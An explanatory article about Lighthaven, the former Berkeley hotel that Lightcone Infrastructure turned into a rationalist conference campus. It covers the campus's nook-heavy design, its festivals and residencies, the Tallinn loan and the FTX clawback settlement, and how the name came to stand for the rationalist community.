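# Lighthaven: the Berkeley campus whose name came to stand for the rationalist scene

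## What is Lighthaven, and what happens there?

Lighthaven is a conference campus of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley, California. Until 2022 it was a hotel, the Rose Garden Inn. Lightcone Infrastructure (Lightcone), the nonprofit behind the internet forum LessWrong, bought it that November, spent about a year rebuilding it and opened it for bookings in September 2023. Its regulars include AI-safety researchers, forecasters and bloggers, and people now often use the name Lighthaven for their whole scene as well as the campus.

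### The people around it

The rationalists are a community that grew up around LessWrong and cares mainly about clear reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. The organisers of Manifest, one of the big conferences at Lighthaven, borrow a definition of them as a "mostly-online subculture" trying to tell truth from falsehood using probability theory, cognitive science and AI. People post essays on LessWrong, often long ones, and readers' votes on them add up to a score called karma. Around the end of 2024, Lightcone Infrastructure put the site's traffic at about 20 million views a year from some 3 million users.

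Effective altruism (EA) is a separate movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. It shares many people and funders with the rationalists.

Lightcone runs the forum LessWrong but is younger than it. LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021) page dates Lightcone's announcement to 1 October 2021. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, has run LessWrong since about 2017. He was also in charge of the first EA Global, which became the effective altruists' main conference series. Lightcone describes its work as "opinionatedly neutral" infrastructure in *The commons without the tragedy*, the front page of Lightcone Commons, its newer grant-making platform. By this it means places where people who disagree strongly can trade ideas and coordinate.

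SneerClub, an online forum devoted to mocking the rationalists, began on Reddit and now also operates on the site awful.systems. One poster, CinnasVerses, has tried to work out who holds the mortgage on the campus.

### A hotel that legally stayed a hotel

In interviews, LessWrong's users kept telling Lightcone that they struggled to find collaborators and get good feedback, and new forum features could do little about either problem. So from 2021 Lightcone turned to physical space. It ran an office in downtown Berkeley for a year or two, then looked for something larger. Staff spotted the future campus, the Rose Garden Inn, in satellite pictures of the East Bay and approached its owners, who had not put it up for sale. Lightcone paid $16.5 million for the inn and spent roughly $6 million more on renovation.

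When it opened, the campus had seven buildings with at least 34 bedrooms between them. The buildings are named alphabetically from the Atrium to the Guesthouse, which is a block away from the others. Bayes House, a big wooden house with nine bedrooms, an attic and gardens that hold over 200 people, has more of the older character than any other building. Bayes' theorem, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is about updating beliefs and is popular with rationalists. The rest of the campus includes offices, a gym, an outdoor bar and a podcast studio.

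Lightcone avoided a good deal of legal trouble by buying a hotel. The site is zoned "Avenue Commercial", the inn had a history of hosting events, and its hotel licence came with the purchase. Lightcone still rents out nightly rooms and conference space, so the legal use did not change and it needed no zoning variance. It operates "by right", meaning it does not need the city's permission for its basic business. A residential property would have required a city council vote, which would have added at least a year and might have ended in a refusal.

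The city still has power over the campus. Lightcone needs permits for most improvements and some repairs, and officials must judge how far an old building has to meet modern code. Neighbours' complaints about guest parking are not supposed to affect that judgement, but it would be naive to assume they never will.

### Nooks, fire pits and very few tables

Lighthaven's design is a response to a complaint about ordinary conference centres. People come to conferences largely to talk to each other, but they usually have to do it standing in a hallway. Nothing there limits the size of the group, so a conversation that began with three people can grow to twenty or more.

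Lighthaven has a very large number of nooks, indoors and out. Each comfortably fits about eight people at most, so when more turn up, some have to sit elsewhere and a second conversation starts. The aim is groups of roughly three to six (Lightcone's account puts the lower end at two), with some privacy from one another but close enough together that a guest can walk around and find the person they came to see. Habryka credits the architect Christopher Alexander, whose book *A Pattern Language* catalogues design rules for towns, buildings and rooms.

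Small groups only help if people can leave the bad ones, which is why Lighthaven has few tables. A guest who puts a plate on a table is more or less committed until the end of the meal, because carrying it to another group looks rude, while someone holding a plate can leave. So organisers plan meals that don't need a knife, and guests who want to work something out together use one of the many whiteboards.

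Most of Berkeley's rain falls between December and March, so the garden also serves as session space for the rest of the year. When the evenings turn cool, people move to the fire pits or take blankets into the nooks.

Not everybody likes the result. One visitor, who came for the METAGAME conference in autumn 2025, found hardly anywhere to start a board game. The visitor argued more broadly that nooks suit private talk, but not shared work that people need to lay out between them, or negotiations in which two small sides may want some physical distance. An organiser who hopes to build a similar venue in Washington had already asked Habryka about the lack of tables, and passed on his answer that it was deliberate, for the reason about plates. The organiser, who loves day-long board games, could see the case for tables but also saw Habryka's point.

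One commenter disputed the theory itself. In their experience, the fire pits are harder to leave than the tables and draw groups of six to ten, while the campus's few picnic tables hold the groups of three to six that the design is meant to encourage. The objection seems fair. If only ease of leaving mattered, the fire pits would have to be removed before the tables, and presumably they stay because people like sitting round a fire.

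At conferences that asked attendees about the venue, Lighthaven's average score up to the end of 2024 was 9.4 out of 10, and the median was 10. Lightcone, the venue's landlord, reported these figures in a fundraising appeal, and they come from people who chose to attend. They measure enjoyment, so they can't settle whether the nooks produce better conversations than a hotel ballroom with good coffee. *In which you attend Inkhaven II*, an affectionate parody by a guest, estimates the campus at "approximately 40% nook by volume".

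Lighthaven's many nooks leave less room for crowds. The campus can comfortably hold a conference of about 500 people, or a party of about 1,000, using around half its floor area. But the largest room, Rat Park ("rat" is the community's slang for rationalist), holds only about 300, and the best-attended sessions of the biggest events strain its capacity.

### Who rents it, and at what price

Outside organisations put on almost all of the events at Lighthaven, and Lightcone Infrastructure supplies the venue and some help running them. Lightcone organised only two events itself in 2025, according to its fundraising appeal that December.

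When Lighthaven opened in 2023, Lightcone quoted $100 to $250 per person per day for conferences and retreats, and $25 to $75 per person for parties. In 2026 the booking site Tagvenue listed Bayes House from $150 per person. Lightcone gives large discounts, and sometimes free use, to projects it thinks are good for the world. It may charge more than the list price to a customer whose next best option would cost much more.

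Lightcone has used a more explicit pricing method with organisations it already knew. The organiser names the highest price at which they would still choose Lighthaven over their next best option, and Lightcone estimates what hosting the event would cost. The difference is the surplus from the deal, which they split. If an organiser would pay up to $60,000 for a weekend that costs Lightcone $20,000 to host, the surplus is $40,000. An even split gives a price of $40,000, which is the hosting cost plus half the surplus. An organiser can pay less by understating their highest price, so the method relies on trust, which may be why Lightcone used it with organisations it knew.

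Hotel stays and office space bring in the rest of the income. Lightcone seems to rent out the offices at about cost, so any operating profit comes from events and hotel stays. The campus came fairly close to covering its costs in 2025, including interest, but in June 2026 bookings for the autumn still looked sparse.

### LessOnline and Manifest

LessOnline is Lightcone's annual gathering, billed as "A Festival of Writers Who are Wrong on the Internet". The first ran from 31 May to 2 June 2024. LessOnline announced a ticket price of $400 minus one cent for each point of the buyer's LessWrong karma, so 10,000 karma took $100 off. Shortly before the festival, Ben, one of the organisers, wrote in *LessOnline Festival Updates Thread* that there were 270 attendees.

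By 2025 the number had passed 600. The regulars include Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays gave LessWrong its start, and the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz. The festival also draws writers from outside the community, such as the economist Scott Sumner. In 2025 about 360 people filled in the feedback form, rating the event 8.5 out of 10 on average and the venue 9.1, a good score given that the campus held more people than it comfortably fits. The net promoter score was 37, which is the percentage of respondents who rated their likelihood of recommending the event 9 or 10 minus the percentage who rated it 6 or less. The first festival only just broke even, while the second made between $50,000 and $100,000.

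The third LessOnline took place on 5–7 June 2026. Its headline price, which no longer included a karma discount, was $550, rising to $675 in April (LessOnline, 2026). In *LessOnline 2026*, the attendee nomagicpill (2026) described staff of leading AI companies mingling over dinner with hedge fund founders and cinematographers, and students talking late into the night in blankets from the "blanket fort".

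Manifest, a conference on prediction markets, follows a week later. In these markets, people trade on whether a future event will happen, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Manifold, which runs a prediction market with a play currency called mana, organises the conference with the funding platform Manifund. Manifest has met at Lighthaven every year since 2023, and its 2024 edition led to a public dispute over the choice of speakers.

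Prediction markets are only part of the programme, as the organisers admit. In 2025 there were talks on the market company Kalshi and on reversible cryopreservation, a poker tournament with former professionals, and an interview in which the guest took niacin, a vitamin that makes the skin flush. The organisers expected 500 to 650 people for 12–14 June 2026. Between the two festivals, Lightcone's campus hosts Summer Camp, four days of shared work, workshops and campfires. In 2026 a single ticket covered both festivals and the camp.

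### Residents and research programmes

Lighthaven hosts weekend festivals, but Lightcone also wants people to stay longer. Habryka compares this to a river and its shore. Visitors flow through for a weekend, or for some weeks on a fellowship. A few come back for several months, and a few of those settle for years, like sediment on a bank. Lightcone hopes the short events will supply the long-term residents, who in turn give newcomers somebody worth meeting.

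Lighthaven has found it much easier to host temporary programmes than to build a permanent research community. LessWrong's *Lighthaven* page lists MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI-safety research with experienced mentors, among the programmes that have used the campus. But around the end of 2024 Lightcone named only six people whom it supported there on a lasting basis, including the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Habryka hoped that the campus would one day house a successor to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an influential centre for research on existential risk that closed in 2024. He had considered setting one up all at once but decided to grow it slowly.

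Inkhaven is a residency whose members must publish a blog post of at least 500 words every day for a month. The first, in November 2025, had 41 writers. They published 1,229 of the 1,230 required posts, plus one of about 300 words by a resident who was experimenting with breaking the rules. More than twenty established writers visited to teach or give feedback. The next round cost $2,000 plus at least $1,500 for a room. About half of the first group had received financial aid.

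Habryka has said that Lighthaven's worth should show partly in better writing on LessWrong, and the Inkhaven residency offers some evidence on this. Its writers produced about 212 of the 748 posts on the forum that November. Their posts averaged 50 karma, against 27.8 for everyone else's, and took 11 of the top 20 places. These results are impressive for people writing to a daily deadline, but they are weaker evidence that the residency improved anyone's writing, because the organisers had picked people whose writing they already liked. The original announcement, *The Inkhaven Residency*, encouraged people with a post or two above 100 karma to apply.

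Residents gave the programme an average rating of 8 out of 10, according to Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Nearly all of them answered the survey, so missing responses can't have skewed the average much. But as one commenter pointed out, people who expected to hate the programme were unlikely to sign up. One resident warmly recommended it but estimated that they wrote well over half of their posts only to meet the daily requirement. Of the 41 residents, 30 kept posting afterwards, at about one post a week each.

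WordPress.com sponsored a second Inkhaven in April 2026. *Links for April 2026* (Slime Mold Time Mold, 2026) reports that there were about 55 residents and that only one missed a midnight deadline. Growth seems to have changed the mood a little. In *A tale of two Inkhavens*, mingyuan found the first group's writing often "like word salad" but full of experiments, with posts in other languages and even songs, and thought the second group told coherent stories but took fewer risks. The organisers thought they would probably run a third in the autumn.

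## Who paid for the campus, and what is disputed about the purchase?

A company owned by Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, lent Lightcone $20 million for the campus, enough for the $16.5 million price and $3.5 million of the renovation. People still argue about the role of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed within days of the purchase, and about whether Lightcone's donors are now in effect paying Tallinn.

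### A rumour in a year of easy money

In 2022 effective altruism had a lot of new money, much of it from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and some people in the movement were uneasy about it. Several posts discussed the subject that spring on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Longterm Wiki lists Nathan Young's "I feel anxious that there is all this money around" from March and "Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics" from April. It also quotes a complaint that an unconditional $50,000 scholarship would attract people who cared more about the money than the cause.

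Later that year, sam 4 mentioned the hotel in *My emotional reaction to the current funding situation* (2022), posted on LessWrong and the EA Forum. The author had asked for £40,000 for six months of AI-safety research, received the full amount, and suspected that asking for 20% more would also have worked. At an all-expenses-paid retreat in the Bay Area, the price written inside the author's hotel room door was $500 a night. Soon afterwards, the author heard a rumour that an "EA-adjacent community" was buying the whole hotel. When people at the retreat started listing on a whiteboard ways to spend what felt like unlimited money, the author walked out, crossed the road and drank beer with some homeless people.

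Habryka replied in the comments that Lightcone might be buying the Rose Garden Inn, but that it was very run down and had let rooms for as little as $70 a night during the pandemic. The rumour about the sale was true, but the $500 room price was misleading because it was a "rack rate", an official price that hardly any guest pays. The author corrected the post. One commenter thought the original wording insinuated something false. A LessWrong moderator was more forgiving, and recalled at least one event that had cost about $500 per person per night, including the venue.

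### The loan and the building work

The sale closed on 4 November 2022. The lender was Slimrock Investments, Tallinn's company in Singapore, according to court papers that CinnasVerses quotes.

The renovation cost more than the loan covered, and water damage and mould pushed the cost close to the top of the range Habryka expected. Around the end of 2024 he put the total at $7 million to $8 million, more than the $6 million or so in Lightcone's fundraising appeal. The gap probably comes from the property next door, which Lightcone bought for $1.2 million and Habryka included in his figure. About $3 million of the total came largely from two funders: Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which advises the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz on his giving, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is Tallinn.

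In 2023 Habryka argued that the campus cost no more than renting. He estimated its yearly cost at $1.15 million, compared with $1.2 million for two floors of a WeWork, a smaller space that Lightcone had previously rented. A reader who had been looking for offices in Berkeley objected that WeWork charges a premium for short, serviced leases. The reader said an ordinary lease on 20,000 square feet, roughly the campus's indoor space by Habryka's figure at the time, would have cost $780,000 to $900,000 a year before negotiation. Habryka agreed that this was also a reasonable comparison. His estimate also assumed that the property would gain 5% in value every year, or about $950,000. Without that gain, the yearly cost would have been nearly twice his estimate.

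### What FTX paid for

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, a week after the sale. Lightcone and the FTX estate, the administrators who recover money for FTX's creditors, agree that FTX gave Lightcone grants and put up a $1 million deposit on the hotel. Lightcone denies that FTX's money bought the hotel, a claim people often confuse with the other two.

Habryka wrote in 2024 that Lightcone received about $4 million in grants in 2022. Lightcone had spent almost all of this by the time FTX collapsed, mostly on its Berkeley offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for technical research. The estate's figure seems to be higher. According to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024), the court filings describe a $2 million grant in March 2022 and 14 more transfers worth $2.9 million, in addition to the deposit.

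That totals $5.9 million, while Habryka puts the figure at $5 million. Protos may have counted the deposit twice, since the figure in its own headline is $5 million. Another possible explanation is that the transfers went to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the nonprofit that was then Lightcone's legal and financial host, and some of the money may have been for CFAR's other work.

The deposit was meant to sit in escrow, held by a neutral company until the sale went through. FTX's foundation wired it to the title company in two payments of $500,000. FTX's estate called it a loan that nobody had repaid. Habryka replied that Lightcone had never owned the money. It was due to be returned just as FTX was collapsing, and the title company got no answer at the address it had. Habryka's best guess in 2024 was that the title company still held the money.

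Habryka told reporters, "No FTX funds were used in the purchase of Lighthaven." Tallinn's loan supports this, since it more than covered the price and the estate's own complaint describes it as the money for the purchase and renovation.

Still, FTX helped bring about the purchase. According to the estate, FTX's foundation and CFAR discussed the hotel throughout 2022 as a retreat centre for effective altruists. Lightcone Infrastructure acknowledges that FTX encouraged it to "expand aggressively", but says FTX never gave it money directly for Lighthaven. FTX money could have helped indirectly. If FTX paid the office rent, Lightcone could spend another donor's grant on plumbing. Habryka has said that the building project did cut into the funding Lightcone received that year.

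Habryka guesses that Lighthaven made sense in hindsight even without FTX, but that without FTX nobody would have taken the risk of funding it beforehand. Around the end of 2024, he reasoned roughly that if the campus was worth the $20 million Lightcone owed on it, Lightcone's net spending on it had been about $3 million in grants for the renovation and $1.5 million in operating losses. Keeping the old offices would have cost about $2 million over the same period, so Lighthaven had cost about $2.5 million more.

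The $20 million resale price is the weak part of the estimate. Habryka thought most buyers would turn the campus back into an ordinary hotel and might pay only about $15 million, which would triple the extra cost to $7.5 million. He preferred the $20 million figure because Lightcone had shown that the site could work as a conference venue, so someone else could presumably use it for weddings or corporate events.

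### The lawsuit and the settlement

The FTX estate sued CFAR, Lightcone, the company that held the hotel and FTX's own foundation in the Delaware bankruptcy court on 13 May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The claim was for "fraudulent transfer", which does not necessarily mean that the recipient did anything fraudulent. When a company goes bankrupt, its administrators can often demand back money that it gave away shortly beforehand, even from a charity that knew nothing of any fraud. Lightcone had received all of its FTX money between March and October 2022.

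The Guardian made the suit public in an article that also attacked the choice of speakers at Manifest. Protos later reported that the estate complained CFAR had ignored its messages for months in 2023 and replied only after the estate went to court for information. Habryka admitted leaving some of the messages unanswered. He had spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and said that practically every one he interviewed advised him to wait. He came to think the advice was "kind of a mistake", and added that "my lawyer told me so" is generally a bad excuse for immoral behaviour.

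Habryka had often written about the harm effective altruists might have done through their ties to FTX, and a commenter on the EA Forum asked him why Lightcone had not simply given its FTX money back. He answered that Lightcone had already spent or committed the money when the fraud came to light, and had run out of cash by early 2023. He had asked both of its big funders for money to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF gave barely enough to cover existing bills. Lightcone offered the FTX estate about $700,000, a large part of its cash and assets, but the estate rejected the offer without making a counter-offer.

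A commenter noted that this came to about 17.5 cents for each dollar of grants. There was also a moral objection that a charity that spends a tainted donation gets some good out of it, while the victims of the fraud get nothing. This seems to me a good reason to pay something back, though it doesn't establish how much.

The American arm of Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity for effective altruist projects, had agreed to return all $22.5 million it received from FTX in 2022. Habryka guessed in *Habryka's quick takes* that Open Philanthropy was paying for this. If so, the difference between the two charities was partly that one had a rich backer willing to pay.

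Lightcone Infrastructure and the FTX estate settled before the end of 2024. Lightcone says it returned around half of what FTX had given it and spent another 15% on legal fees, but it doesn't give dollar amounts. If the grants came to $4 million, the estate received roughly $2 million and the lawyers $600,000.

Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation, a company that works mainly for him, provided $1.7 million towards the settlement, probably most of it. Of this, $1.29 million was an advance on later donations. Tallinn now gives Lightcone only half of what SFF recommends, until he has held back $1.29 million, so SFF has to recommend about $2.6 million before Lightcone receives its grants in full again. The remaining $410,000 or so was in effect a gift. Lightcone says that, after some complicated negotiations, Tallinn thought it fairer to recover $1.29 million than the full $1.7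 million.

### SneerClub asks who owns Lighthaven

On 16 April 2026, CinnasVerses returned on SneerClub to the question of who owns Lighthaven, which had come up the previous December. Lightcone described the campus as its own, but CFAR had listed it on its tax returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 return showed about $22 million in land, buildings and equipment, and about $20.8 million in secured debt.

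Lightcone's change in legal status explains much of this. Lightcone began as a project of CFAR, and such projects usually aren't separate legal entities, so CFAR owned the campus through a subsidiary. Lightcone has since become a separate charity, and by June 2026 the campus belonged to Lighthaven LLC, which Lightcone owns. The handover was untidy because in late 2024 Lightcone was already raising money as a separate charity and describing the campus as its property, while CFAR still reported the campus to the tax authorities for that year.

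The thread's more serious charge concerns the loan. According to the court papers, Slimrock holds a deed of trust on the property, which works much like a mortgage. If Lightcone stops paying, Slimrock can force a sale or take the campus. CinnasVerses concludes that people who donate to Lightcone are really paying Slimrock, and that Tallinn may be collecting tax deductions for gifts to a charity whose largest expense is repaying him.

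The claim about donors is partly true. Money from events and hotel stays covers much of the yearly payment, but donors make up any shortfall, and in 2025 they also paid all of a $1 million instalment left over from 2024. The claim about tax deductions is speculation, because CinnasVerses gives no evidence that Tallinn takes any. The loan doesn't look like a good way for him to make money either, since its rate is 5% and Habryka guessed in 2023 that Tallinn's other investments had been earning 10% to 20% a year. Tallinn has also let Lightcone pay late.

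Habryka added to the confusion when people asked whether the campus was at risk. He replied that a company of Tallinn's owned "100% of the equity", though the details were "a bit messy". Taken literally, this contradicts the tax returns, since a lender with a deed of trust does not own the property. But "equity" can also mean a property's value minus the debt on it. Lightcone owed $20 million on a campus that Habryka valued at about $20 million, so on that reading Tallinn's loan took up its entire value and other creditors would have gained little by seizing it. Habryka may have meant this, which would explain why he was not worried.

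### Is the $1 million interest?

Lightcone pays Slimrock $1 million a year, which is 5% of $20 million, and calls this interest. In a later comment, CinnasVerses instead called it a 20-year repayment plan on an interest-free loan.

Lightcone would pay $20 million over 20 years either way. If the payments are interest, it will still owe the original $20 million at the end, but if they are repayments, it will owe nothing on the campus.

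The evidence favours interest. Habryka wrote in 2023 of "5% annual interest", and Lightcone has used the same word in its budgets and appeals since. A June 2026 description of the finances calls the loan an interest-only mortgage. CFAR's debt of $20.8 million at the end of 2024 also fits a loan with no principal repaid, but this is weaker evidence because the figure may include a mortgage that CFAR seems to have had on another property, in Bodega Bay.

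The repayment theory is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the SneerClub argument. An interest-free loan would cost Tallinn money every year through inflation (about half a million dollars, by CinnasVerses's own estimate), so he would be subsidising Lightcone rather than profiting from its donors.

### Can the campus pay its way?

Lighthaven has both earned more and cost more to run than Lightcone expected. The figures below are in millions of dollars and come from Lightcone's last two appeals. The 2024 figures are estimates Lightcone made late that year.

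| | 2024 | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Running costs | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Interest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Balance | −0.8 | 0 | −0.4 |

About $300,000 of the 2025 costs was property tax. Lightcone Infrastructure has applied for an exemption, a process that takes two to three years. If it is granted, Lightcone would get the money back, and its loss for 2025 would shrink to about $100,000.

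In a rosier description of the finances from June 2026, the 2025 operating profit was $850,000 before interest, and a rise in revenue from $3.25 million to $3.5 million should be enough to cover the full $1 million. A SneerClub commenter doubted that 8% more revenue could bring 18% more profit. It could if most costs are fixed, because Lightcone would need to keep $150,000 of the extra $250,000. The commenter's stronger objection is that the $850,000 seems to leave out most of the property tax, on the assumption that the exemption will be granted.

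Lightcone's own forecast for 2026 was more cautious, at $100,000 to $200,000 of extra revenue. MATS, the AI-safety mentoring programme, had booked the campus for five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of the year's revenue. It was now moving to its own space. Lightcone expected to earn more in the long run by renting the campus to others in those months, because MATS paid less per day than almost any other client, but it did not expect to fill the whole gap within a year.

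### Two close fundraisers

Lightcone has had to ask the public for money because it lost most of its support from large funders. FTX collapsed, Moskovitz's foundation stopped accepting Open Philanthropy's recommendations to fund Lightcone, and the settlement halved its funding through SFF. Lightcone's yearly spending fell from about $8 million to $3 million. In 2023 the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each. When a reader suggested in late 2024 that the staff halve their salaries, Habryka replied that they had already done so for the past six to eight months and that he was taking no pay.

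Lightcone sought $3 million in its appeal that winter, partly because Tallinn had let it defer the interest due in November 2024 until March 2025. The appeal had raised just over $2.1 million when it closed in January 2025. Lightcone considered borrowing against the property next door, but banks offered poor terms. In mid-2025, extra grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, another effective altruist grant-maker, allowed Lightcone to make the late payment.

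Lightcone needed $3.1 million in donations for 2025 to cover that payment, the campus's $400,000 loss, and the $1.7 million cost of LessWrong and other projects. It received almost exactly that much, and when it next appealed for donations, in December, it had less than a month's spending in the bank.

This time Lightcone Infrastructure asked for $2 million to carry on as before and hoped for $3 million. With $1.4 million, it would mortgage the property next door and barely keep going. With less, Habryka expected to shut Lightcone down and start selling Lighthaven, though he promised to find a home for LessWrong's content. SFF offered to add 12.5% to donations of up to $2.6 million. The rate would have been 25% if Tallinn had not been holding back money for the settlement.

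By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), showed $1,457,155. That was well short of the $2 million goal but about $57,000 more than the minimum Habryka had said he needed to avoid selling. The total excludes any gifts that reached Lightcone by other routes.

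## How did "Lighthaven" come to stand for the rationalist scene?

In 2023 "Lighthaven" was the name of a venue. By autumn 2024 people also used it as a name for the rationalists' headquarters, and by mid-2026 some used it for a kind of place that other cities might build. These dates come from written examples, so people may well have talked this way earlier.

### From venue to "rationalist HQ"

Lightcone doesn't seem to have explained the name publicly. One LessWrong reader guessed that it meant "a Haven for the Light". It may also echo Lightcone's own name, a physics term for the region of space and time that light from an event can reach.

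At first people discussed Lighthaven as they would any venue. In the comments on the 2023 announcement, *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings*, someone recommended Atlantis, another Berkeley event space, to organisers who couldn't use Lighthaven. Another reader couldn't find the address. Moderators removed the address from a comment, and a reply explained that it was intentionally left off the website.

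Scott Alexander regularly advertises events on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, so his posts provide a dated record of what came next. In *Open Thread 329*, from May 2024, he mentioned Lighthaven only as the host of LessOnline and Manifest. He also told readers who couldn't afford a ticket about a free meetup "at Lightcone", so the name had not quite settled.

That autumn Alexander called Lighthaven "the rationalist HQ in Berkeley" in a notice preserved by an unofficial index of his blog. He was advertising a reading group on the Sequences, the Yudkowsky essays that founded the movement, and mentioned that it had already met once. It first met on 5 September 2024, according to *First Lighthaven Sequences Reading Group*. The index places the notice before one for a trading course that began on 6 November, so he probably wrote it in September or October. It may be the earliest clear example in print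 of someone calling Lighthaven the rationalist headquarters.

By then he was promoting the campus so often that he joked in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 352* that his life had "turned into advertising everything that happens at Lighthaven". In another notice that season, he promised to advertise nothing more from Lighthaven that year unless it was extra-important. The next August he advertised Inkhaven in *Open Thread 393*, where he called Lighthaven "the rationalist community campus in Berkeley".

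### The New York Times finds a temple

Cade Metz brought the name to a much larger audience on 4 August 2025, with a New York Times article called "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion". *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley*, a hostile report in the newsletter The Nerd Reich, quotes the article's opening, in which Metz described the old hotel as "a temple to the pursuit of artificial intelligence" and the rationalists' "de facto headquarters". "Temple" went further than Alexander's description from almost a year earlier, which had used much the same word as "headquarters".

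Metz argued that the rationalists resemble a religious movement, and that outsiders should care because the tech industry is reckoning with their beliefs. Their central belief, as he put it, is that AI can make life better if it doesn't destroy humanity first. He pointed to recitations from the Sequences and an annual winter solstice gathering with group singing. Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain who has written a book about technology as a religion, told him the community was not far from being a cult. Epstein complained that such groups get people to neglect present problems for the sake of "some fantastical future".

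SFist's *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025) treated Metz's article as fairly kind, and found it strange that he had left out the Zizians, a breakaway group whose members are accused of killings. Many rationalists, however, thought the article was a hit piece. One complained that Metz had chosen to ask an archaeologist and a nun who teaches theology about Lighthaven.

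Eight days after publication, the LessWrong writer ZMD raised the objections with Metz in person. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, ZMD asked why Metz had written of the rationalists' "near-religious concerns about A.I." rather than just "concerns about A.I." Metz replied that he had to explain the community to lay readers and that its own members used the same language or stronger.

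ZMD objected more to the audio commentary, in which Metz said there was no hard evidence that AI would soon match the human brain and called the prediction "an argument based on faith". ZMD argued that rationalists had written hundreds of thousands of words giving their reasons. A reporter could think those reasons were bad, or quote experts who did, but in ZMD's view an uncertain argument about probabilities was different from a leap of faith. Metz answered that people were predicting such a system within a year or two even though nobody knew how to build one.

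They also argued about the evidence. ZMD cited METR, a group that tests AI models and had found that the length of task AI models could complete was doubling every seven months. Metz replied that METR had also found AI tools slowing programmers down, and that trends sometimes stop. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so this trend has sped up. Longer tasks are hard evidence of the kind Metz said was missing, though they don't show that AI will destroy humanity.

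Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, has put the existential threat at more than 50%, and he is unlikely to have got the idea from rationalist blogs. Metz, who had broken the story of Hinton's departure from Google, said that many of Hinton's own students disagreed with him. ZMD thought this made the problem worse, because a reporter shouldn't describe only one side's view as faith when experts disagree.

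One commenter suggested that rationalists and Times readers hear "near-religious" differently. To rationalists, it means that a belief has no evidence behind it. Many Times readers are religious themselves, and might take it to mean that the concern is about the end of the world, makes moral demands and holds a community together. The commenter thought this made it an ideal term for a reporter who wanted to needle rationalists while looking fair to everyone else.

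Metz was right about the religious language. Rationalists make religious jokes about themselves all the time, and in 2026 an admirer of Lighthaven compared it at length to a monastery. That is a reasonable defence of the word "temple", which describes how people gather, but it doesn't support the phrase "based on faith", which is a claim about their evidence.

### Scott Aaronson asks for an initiation

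Two months before the Times article, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson attended LessOnline and came away identifying as a rationalist. In *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now* (Aaronson, 2025), he called Lighthaven "the nerd Shangri-La, or Galt's Gulch, or Shire, or whatever". Galt's Gulch is the valley in Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* where talented people withdraw from society, and the Shire is the hobbits' home in Tolkien.

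One night Aaronson found Alexander sitting on the ground, wrapped in a blanket and looking like a monk. Aaronson said he was finally ready to become a rationalist and asked if there was an initiation ritual. Alexander replied that Aaronson had been initiated a decade earlier without realising it, then corrected this to two decades.

Aaronson had held back for several reasons. The rationalists' obsession with AI used to baffle him. They were mostly people in their twenties living in group houses, while he was a married professor with two children. They had some of the vibes of a cult, with Yudkowsky as guru. Above all, he feared that people whose approval he wanted would sneer at him.

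Progress in AI had already resolved the first objection, and the visit eased others. He saw toddlers running around the campus, went to a session on parenting, and watched people argue with Yudkowsky as they would with anyone else. He thought the place resembled a cult only as much as the Bloomsbury Group or the early Royal Society did.

Lighthaven gave Aaronson somewhere to declare himself a rationalist, but he wrote that all his beliefs were the same as before. He attributed his new indifference to sneering to years of struggle and a more secure place in the world. Some readers saw the campus as the way into the scene. One, who was unemployed and broke, asked whether they could turn up with a laptop and find interesting conversations. Aaronson said probably yes, and told them to contact Habryka or his colleague Ben Pace.

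Mockers also treated the visit as a conversion. In the awful.systems thread *yes scott we know you are*, a poster quoted a Hacker News reader's reaction to the "Galt's Gulch" line, "I guess he's a rhinoceros now". This presumably refers to Eugène Ionesco's play *Rhinoceros*, in which townspeople turn into rhinoceroses one after another.

### A "Lighthaven-shaped hole" in Washington

The name has also inspired other names. Lightcone called its writing residency Inkhaven, though Alexander thought it should have been "Writehaven". Halfhaven, in autumn 2025, was an online challenge to write posts at half Inkhaven's pace. Participants could live anywhere, so by then "-haven" could refer to a writing program without a building.

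*Lighthaven DC* (JohnofCharleston, 2026), a feasibility study for a counterpart in Washington, is the clearest evidence that "a Lighthaven" can mean a type of building. JohnofCharleston, the self-described bureaucrat who asked Habryka about the tables, argues that Washington has "a Lighthaven-shaped hole" because politicians are getting interested in AI, but the people who could explain it to them are scattered across bars, offices and group houses.

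He then works out the smallest venue that would fill the gap, a "Minimum Viable Lighthaven". It would have suitable zoning and about 12,000 square feet, a quarter of it in one large room. He concludes that the founder should probably buy a church. The project would need about $18 million, roughly two-thirds of it from a mortgage.

This plan leaves out much of the original. Washington's weather rules out relying on a garden, and hotel rooms are optional. Even so, some existing places would not qualify. Workshop House, a Washington group house that he likes very much, has only 2,500 square feet for events and must put its residents first. Co-working spaces feel like somebody else's office. He still wants a place where people "think out loud", with regular events and some people who are there all the time.

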